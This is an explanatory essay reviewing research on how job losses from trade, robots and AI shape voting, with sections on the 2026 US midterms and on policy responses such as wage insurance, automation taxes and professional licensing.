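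Economic shocks can change votes by changing cultural attitudes, so putting both into one statistical model can hide the economic effect. Some researchers do this to test economic and cultural explanations against each other, and conclude that the economy didn't matter if the economic factor loses its effect. Agnolin's *Essays on the Material Origins of Political Change* (2025) includes a chapter, written with Colantone and Stanig, on why this method misleads. Suppose plant closures make 10 people in every 100 worried about immigration, and all 10 vote for a nationalist party because of that worry. A model that controls for worry compares only equally worried people, among whom closures make no difference, so it would find no effect even though closures caused all 10 votes.

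Agnolin, Colantone and Stanig tested this on published work. British people in regions more exposed to Chinese imports were more likely to support leaving the European Union, but the effect disappeared when the model controlled for views on whether immigration was good for cultural life. Import exposure had made those views more negative. They found something similar in Diana Mutz's influential study of the 2016 American election, which concluded that status threat mattered and economic hardship did not. Their case against that study is weaker because it depends on how people rated their own finances, and Republicans may have rated theirs worse partly because a Democrat was president.

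Local decline would explain why neighbors of the unemployed changed their votes. In *Populism in Place*, Broz, Frieden and Weymouth trace the backlash against globalization to communities that had been deteriorating for decades as industrial jobs disappeared. In a review of the trade research, Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2021) conclude that globalization caused at least part of the backlash, through lasting losses among people who could not easily change jobs. However, economic damage to a place doesn't always change its vote. Baccini and Weymouth cite a study in which voters in counties with larger increases in foreclosures during the Great Recession punished the president's party no more than voters in other counties did.

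Studies of trade support *blame* as an explanation. Yotam Margalit found that American voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost for other reasons. They punished it less where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. Blame on foreigners can't be the whole explanation, because robots also increased support for the radical right. Voters may have blamed immigrants or political elites for jobs lost to robots.

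These four explanations don't settle why people who lost ground turned to the right instead of to parties that promised more redistribution. In an interview in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suggested that the decline of trade unions was part of the reason. Agnolin and colleagues later found that unions lost members in European regions more exposed to robots, mainly because jobs moved to industries where few workers are unionized. Agnolin also found that in parts of the United States where robots had spread further, fewer people from the most affected occupations ran for office. Unions once tied many factory workers to left-wing parties, but office workers in insurance or software often don't belong to one.

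### Automation without a backlash

New technology can also make voters more content. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll combined a survey that followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 with data on each industry's investment in computers and software. In industries that invested more, workers with medium or high levels of education earned more and became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or the party in government. The effect of automation on an election therefore depends on how many people gain or lose from it and how many in each group vote. If AI reduced the pay of educated professionals, it would hurt many of the voters whom earlier digital technology had made more content.

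Telling people about automation doesn't seem to change what they want from government. In three survey experiments, Baobao Zhang gave American workers information about the effect of automation on jobs. They became more convinced that it threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed about the same. Reading a few paragraphs in a survey affects people less than losing a job or seeing coworkers laid off, so the experiments can't rule out that real layoffs would change people's views. But they are evidence against the idea that voters would drop their opposition to trade and immigration if they learned that machines had taken the jobs.

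## What is known about the politics of AI job loss

Places that lost factory jobs moved to the right on average, but the workers exposed to AI are a different group. Most work in offices, more are women and graduates, and in the United States many live in places that already vote Democratic. Researchers have only begun to study how these workers vote, and nearly all the studies measure exposure to AI or expectations about it, rather than how people voted after losing a job to AI.

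### What workers expect from AI

In a representative survey of Britain, *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that 24 percent of workers expected to lose from AI at work and 10 percent expected to gain. These expectations partly matched researchers' ratings of job exposure to AI, but they also varied with education, sex, age and sector. People who expected to lose and people who expected to gain supported redistribution about equally, but they differed over immigration and over investment in education and training.

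Higher-paid American workers are more hopeful about AI. In an August 2026 poll by Ipsos and Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group, about 40 percent of workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $50,000, Semafor reported. Black workers were more likely than white workers to predict that AI would replace them. The income pattern is the opposite of what exposure ratings would suggest, since exposed workers earn more on average, but well-paid workers may also have more control over how they use AI and more savings if they lose their jobs.

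Answers also depend on whether a pollster asks about AI in general or about jobs. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people whether they were optimistic about AI's future development. Men were optimistic by 48 to 39 percent, while women were slightly pessimistic, by 43 to 40. Black respondents were optimistic by 47 to 33, although Black respondents in the Ipsos poll expressed greater fear of replacement. Adults under 35 were also optimistic, by 47 to 36, although young people have so far lost the most work.

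Many people worry more about AI's effect on the country than on themselves. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 56 percent of voters thought AI hurt American job creation and 21 percent thought it helped (Balara 2026). When asked about their own lives, 30 percent said AI hurt and 26 percent said it helped.

### Two European studies that disagree

Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people in Western Europe whose occupations were more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall argues that these workers expect AI to raise their pay without adding much to their risk of losing work, and so see less reason to pay for a bigger safety net.

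Padilla's *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* finds, by contrast, that across 26 European countries, people in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support radical-right parties. Padilla attributes this to falling trust in politics and to workers wrongly blaming migration for what technology does to their jobs.

The findings probably differ partly because the studies used different measures and covered different periods. Padilla scored occupations by how far their tasks overlap with what AI patents describe, and used rounds 8 to 10 of the European Social Survey, conducted between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Few office workers then had reason to think about AI that could write their reports, so the association may reflect earlier software, or something else about those occupations. Lall's explanation requires workers to have formed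 a view of AI's benefits, which is more plausible for recent years.

Measures of exposure to AI also rank jobs differently. An index by Edward Felten and colleagues, used in several political studies, ranks education managers and psychologists at the top, while Anthropic's usage data rank computer programmers and customer service representatives highest. Findings about how "exposed" workers vote can therefore describe quite different people, depending on the measure.

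The countries differ too, since Padilla's sample includes some outside Western Europe. Both results can also be true on average even if people in the same occupation move in opposite directions. For example, most accountants could expect to gain and vote for the mainstream right while a frightened minority moves to the radical right.

Padilla's evidence that trust and migration explain the association is weaker than the evidence for the association itself. Someone who distrusted politicians long before AI might blame migrants and vote for the radical right whatever their occupation. Lall's finding depends on workers expecting to do well. If firms began laying off the accountants who now expect higher pay, those accountants would lose that reason to oppose redistribution.

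### What experiments and student surveys add

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who encounters AI. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 of the participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

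In a study by Haslberger and colleagues, participants who used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their jobs than those who didn't. They viewed AI more favorably and were less likely to want the government to limit it, but they also supported more generous social policies and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers suggest that users expected to benefit themselves but worried about everyone else. They came up with this explanation after planning the study, and had originally predicted that using AI would make people fear for their own jobs. All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, and half an hour with a 2023 model may tell us little about how people react when a current one can do most of their job.

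Seeing AI do one's own work may have a different effect. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which workers watched videos of language models performing the core task of their occupation. The videos changed workers' support for restrictions such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The two experiments suggest that people think about the safety net when they encounter AI as a helpful tool and about rules for AI when they encounter it as a rival.

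Battiston and colleagues also ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the group that read no political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Reading an invented politician's warning about AI and jobs raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. But the warning did little to mobilize people, and optimistic or balanced messages made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. About 3 percent of the whole sample actually signed one. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had not made AI a central issue.

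Inglese studied people with more at stake, British students whose fields lead to exposed jobs. Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, used a survey that followed the same people from 2017 to 2024 and scored 18 fields of study. In simplified form, a field's score is:

F = Σ_j p_j × a_j × v_j

Here p is the chance that a graduate of the field enters occupation j, a is that occupation's exposure to AI, and v is the percentage change in its advertised vacancies. If 60 percent of law graduates enter legal jobs with an exposure of 0.8, and vacancies there fall by 20 percent, those jobs contribute 0.6 × 0.8 × −20, or −9.6. If 90 percent of nursing graduates enter nursing jobs with an exposure of 0.2, and vacancies there fall by 5 percent, those jobs contribute 0.9 × 0.2 × −5, or −0.9.

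Students in the more threatened fields became slightly more favorable to redistribution and more left-wing. For a typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation), support for redistribution rose by less than 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and some of the effects appeared with only one or two of the three exposure indices Inglese tried. Support for Labour rose by one percentage point with one index and not at all with the others. Support for Reform UK, the radical-right party, did not change.

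Britain had a Conservative government for almost the whole period, so the students who moved to Labour may have been voting against the party in power. Inglese raises the possibility that pessimism could eventually lead graduates to support the radical right instead. The survey shows no sign of this shift, but it mostly covers students who had not yet spent years in jobs below their qualifications.

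### AI jobs and American voting

The one detailed study of AI and American election results measures jobs that AI created. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of online ads for AI-related jobs in each county with the number of unemployed people, then examines how the presidential vote changed between 2020 and 2024. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure of demand for AI workers raised the Democratic share by 3.4 percentage points, with gains of about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 in Democratic strongholds.

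AI jobs may have helped the Democrats for two reasons. First, moderate voters in places with more AI jobs reported lower unemployment and were more likely to back the Democrats, who held the presidency. Second, AI jobs attracted educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic. If the first reason is right, a similar boom under a Republican president should help Republicans.

The estimate is surprisingly large, more than three times the presidential shift that Autor and colleagues found from Chinese imports, for a rise of only about 0.1 percent in AI's share of the job market. Antoniades and colleagues adjusted for robots, imports, the pandemic and broad changes in local conditions, but counties that hire AI specialists differ from others in so many ways that some of the 3.4 points may have another cause. The study also can't show what happens where AI removes jobs, which might be in counties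 with few AI vacancies and many claims clerks.

Workers exposed to AI live disproportionately in Democratic areas. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) estimates each county's exposure by combining Anthropic's usage data with the county's mix of occupations. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, and those 62 held 75 percent of the group's population. The Democratic counties include San Francisco, Manhattan and Santa Clara County (San Jose). Muro and colleagues attribute the pattern to where office jobs are, and say it is not evidence that AI changes how people vote.

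This could limit how much a backlash changes who wins. If programmers in San Francisco voted even more heavily for Democrats, the party would still win the same seats. They could have more effect in Democratic primaries, by choosing candidates who want stricter rules for AI. Some exposed places are competitive, though. Arizona and Georgia, both swing states in 2024, are among the 15 most exposed states, while Nevada, another swing state, ranks last.

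### The November 2026 midterms

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and that anger over data centers helped them in key races. Well-funded groups that favored faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

Data centers were the clearest AI issue on the ballot. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the side opposing them won 40 of 41 local contests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. Most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but still voted for their own party.

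Residents who opposed data centers complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, so their opposition does not measure anger about lost jobs. Jobs did come up at times. Mills reports that people in focus groups described data centers as places where "nobody actually works". In Pennsylvania, the Democratic candidate Paige Cognetti ran an advertisement comparing data centers with earlier companies that "left us with their mess to clean up" (Garekar 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*). The comparison drew on the region's memory of industrial decline, though most of the jobs AI threatens are in offices.

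In a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, 1 percent of respondents said AI decided their vote, the lowest share for any issue. This is compatible with the CBS result, because an issue can matter to half of voters even if almost none consider it the main one. Voters in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) most often named the economy as the top issue, at about 40 percent, followed by the state of democracy, at about 30 percent.

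Questions about the country's biggest problem may miss some concern about AI and work. When Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters this question in June, 1 percent chose AI and 10 percent chose jobs and the economy. A bookkeeper worried about being replaced by AI could reasonably have given either answer.

Published exit polls don't show whether the hiring gap contributed to the swing among young voters, because none compares young people in AI-exposed occupations with young people in other work. About 70 percent of voters under 30 backed the Democratic House candidate, after splitting roughly evenly between the parties in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). The swing may have had broader causes, since Hispanic and Black voters and people with household incomes below $50,000 also moved toward the Democrats,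 and most voters reported hardship from inflation. About 60 percent of the young voters said opposing Trump was a reason for their choice.

### Whether a backlash would resemble the one after factory losses

The effect of AI job loss on elections depends partly on whether displaced people vote. Thomas Kurer, who surveyed routine workers, and the Institute for the Future of Work both find that people who fear decline move to the radical right, while people already in hardship tend to withdraw from politics. Laid-off professionals may be less likely to withdraw, since educated people vote more regularly and have savings to fall back on. So one professional layoff could affect an election more than one clerical layoff.

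Displaced graduates are too few to change many election results by themselves. The roughly 150,000 young people missing from jobs exposed to AI average about 345 per House district, and some of them don't vote. Voters under 30 were about a tenth of the electorate in 2026. A larger political response would have to come from people who have not lost work, such as the graduates' parents or older colleagues who think they will lose their jobs next.

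Education makes AI layoffs less likely to simply repeat the political effects of factory layoffs. Graduates are more liberal on immigration than people without degrees, and the British students moved left, if they moved at all. But white and Black American voters responded to factory layoffs in opposite directions, and clerical workers and professionals are racially mixed groups, so a national average would probably hide similar differences after AI layoffs.

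There is almost no evidence on how women in clerical work would respond politically to losing their jobs to AI. Men held most of the factory jobs in the voting studies, and the gap between men and women in optimism about AI is modest. Clerical job losses also rarely make the news, because they are spread across many workplaces, such as dental offices that stop replacing their receptionists, whereas a factory closure hits a town in one day. Lawyers, academics and journalists can get public attention more easily, because they write for a living or know people who do.

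Few American office workers outside government belong to a union, which leaves other groups more room to decide whom those workers blame for job losses. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, told a *Newsweek* event that young union members in Michigan feared spending years training and going into debt for careers that AI might close off.

Neither party has yet claimed the issue. In a July 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 51 percent of Americans said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) cites a March NBC poll in which 20 percent trusted Republicans more on AI and 19 percent trusted Democrats more. After the trade shock, angry voters could support a party that promised tariffs, but there is no equally familiar promise about AI.

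### What different groups would ask for

Voters broadly agree that government should do more about AI. Bove reports that 65 percent of respondents to a University of Pennsylvania survey, including 53 percent of Republicans, said government regulated AI too little. In Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81 percent considered it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. This agreement shows little about which plan voters want, and the groups' interests differ on that question.

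*Wage insurance* pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Suppose it covers half the difference for two years, up to $10,000 in total. A clerk whose pay falls by 15 percent from $45,000 would receive $6,750, half of the two-year loss. A professional whose pay falls by 20 percent from $150,000 would receive $10,000, a sixth of the loss. A graduate who was never hired would receive nothing, because there is no earlier wage to insure.

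A flat tax on automated jobs would also affect the groups unequally, protecting clerks better than professionals. In the earlier example, in which AI costs 30 percent of the wage, automation saves a firm $31,500 on a clerk and $105,000 on a professional. A tax of $14,000 per job would take 44 percent of the saving on the clerk but 13 percent of the saving on the professional.

| Policy | Case A: clerical workers | Case B: professionals | Case C: graduates never hired |
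|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Covers half of the loss | Covers a sixth of the loss | Pays nothing |
| Retraining | Hard to use without income for living costs | Easier to afford, but many related jobs are exposed too | Comes just after an expensive degree |
| Limits on layoffs | Protect current staff | Protect current staff | No protection, and perhaps fewer openings |
| Flat tax per automated job | Stronger deterrent | Weaker deterrent | Hard to apply to jobs that never existed |

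Limits on layoffs would miss most of the job loss so far, because it has come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. Such limits could add to the loss, since a firm that can't easily dismiss staff has a reason to hire cautiously. Mamo also pointed out that officials would struggle to enforce the limits or establish whether AI caused a particular layoff.

Haslberger and colleagues review studies of earlier technology, most of which find that workers at risk want compensation, such as unemployment benefits, more than retraining. Politicians often offer retraining first. Semafor reports that Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative rejected a universal basic income and suggested that a public stake in AI companies could be part of a solution. Such a stake would pay people without requiring them to prove that they lost a job to AI.

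### Why organized professionals may win more protection

Some professions can use licensing rules to protect their work without winning an election. American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to represent clients in court or give legal advice, so a software company can't simply replace them. Bar associations have the expertise and money to defend those rules. Workers who answer customers' calls or process insurance claims lack this protection because their jobs don't require a license.

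Unions can do something similar. After striking for nearly five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that stops Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. Film and television writers are hard to replace at short notice and work for a few large studios. Clerical workers, by contrast, are spread across almost every employer, so a strike at one insurer would affect few of them.

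Geography also limits the political influence of the exposed workers least able to find new jobs. They are a small minority in every metropolitan area, so few members of Congress represent a district where they dominate. Towns that depended on furniture making had less trouble getting a representative to speak for their industry. Clerical workers are numerous nationally, but they would need an organization to turn their numbers into political pressure.

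Not every professional in case B has this advantage. Software developers have no license to protect them and are rarely unionized. Some clerical workers, such as school secretaries in states with strong public-sector unions, are better organized than developers. AI companies can also spend money to oppose any new restriction. Mills reports that Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in 2025.

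Protections that professionals win for themselves may not help new graduates. A licensing rule can require a lawyer to sign a contract, but it can't require the firm to hire an associate to draft it. If AI does the drafting, the rule protects the partner's job but doesn't help a law graduate find one.
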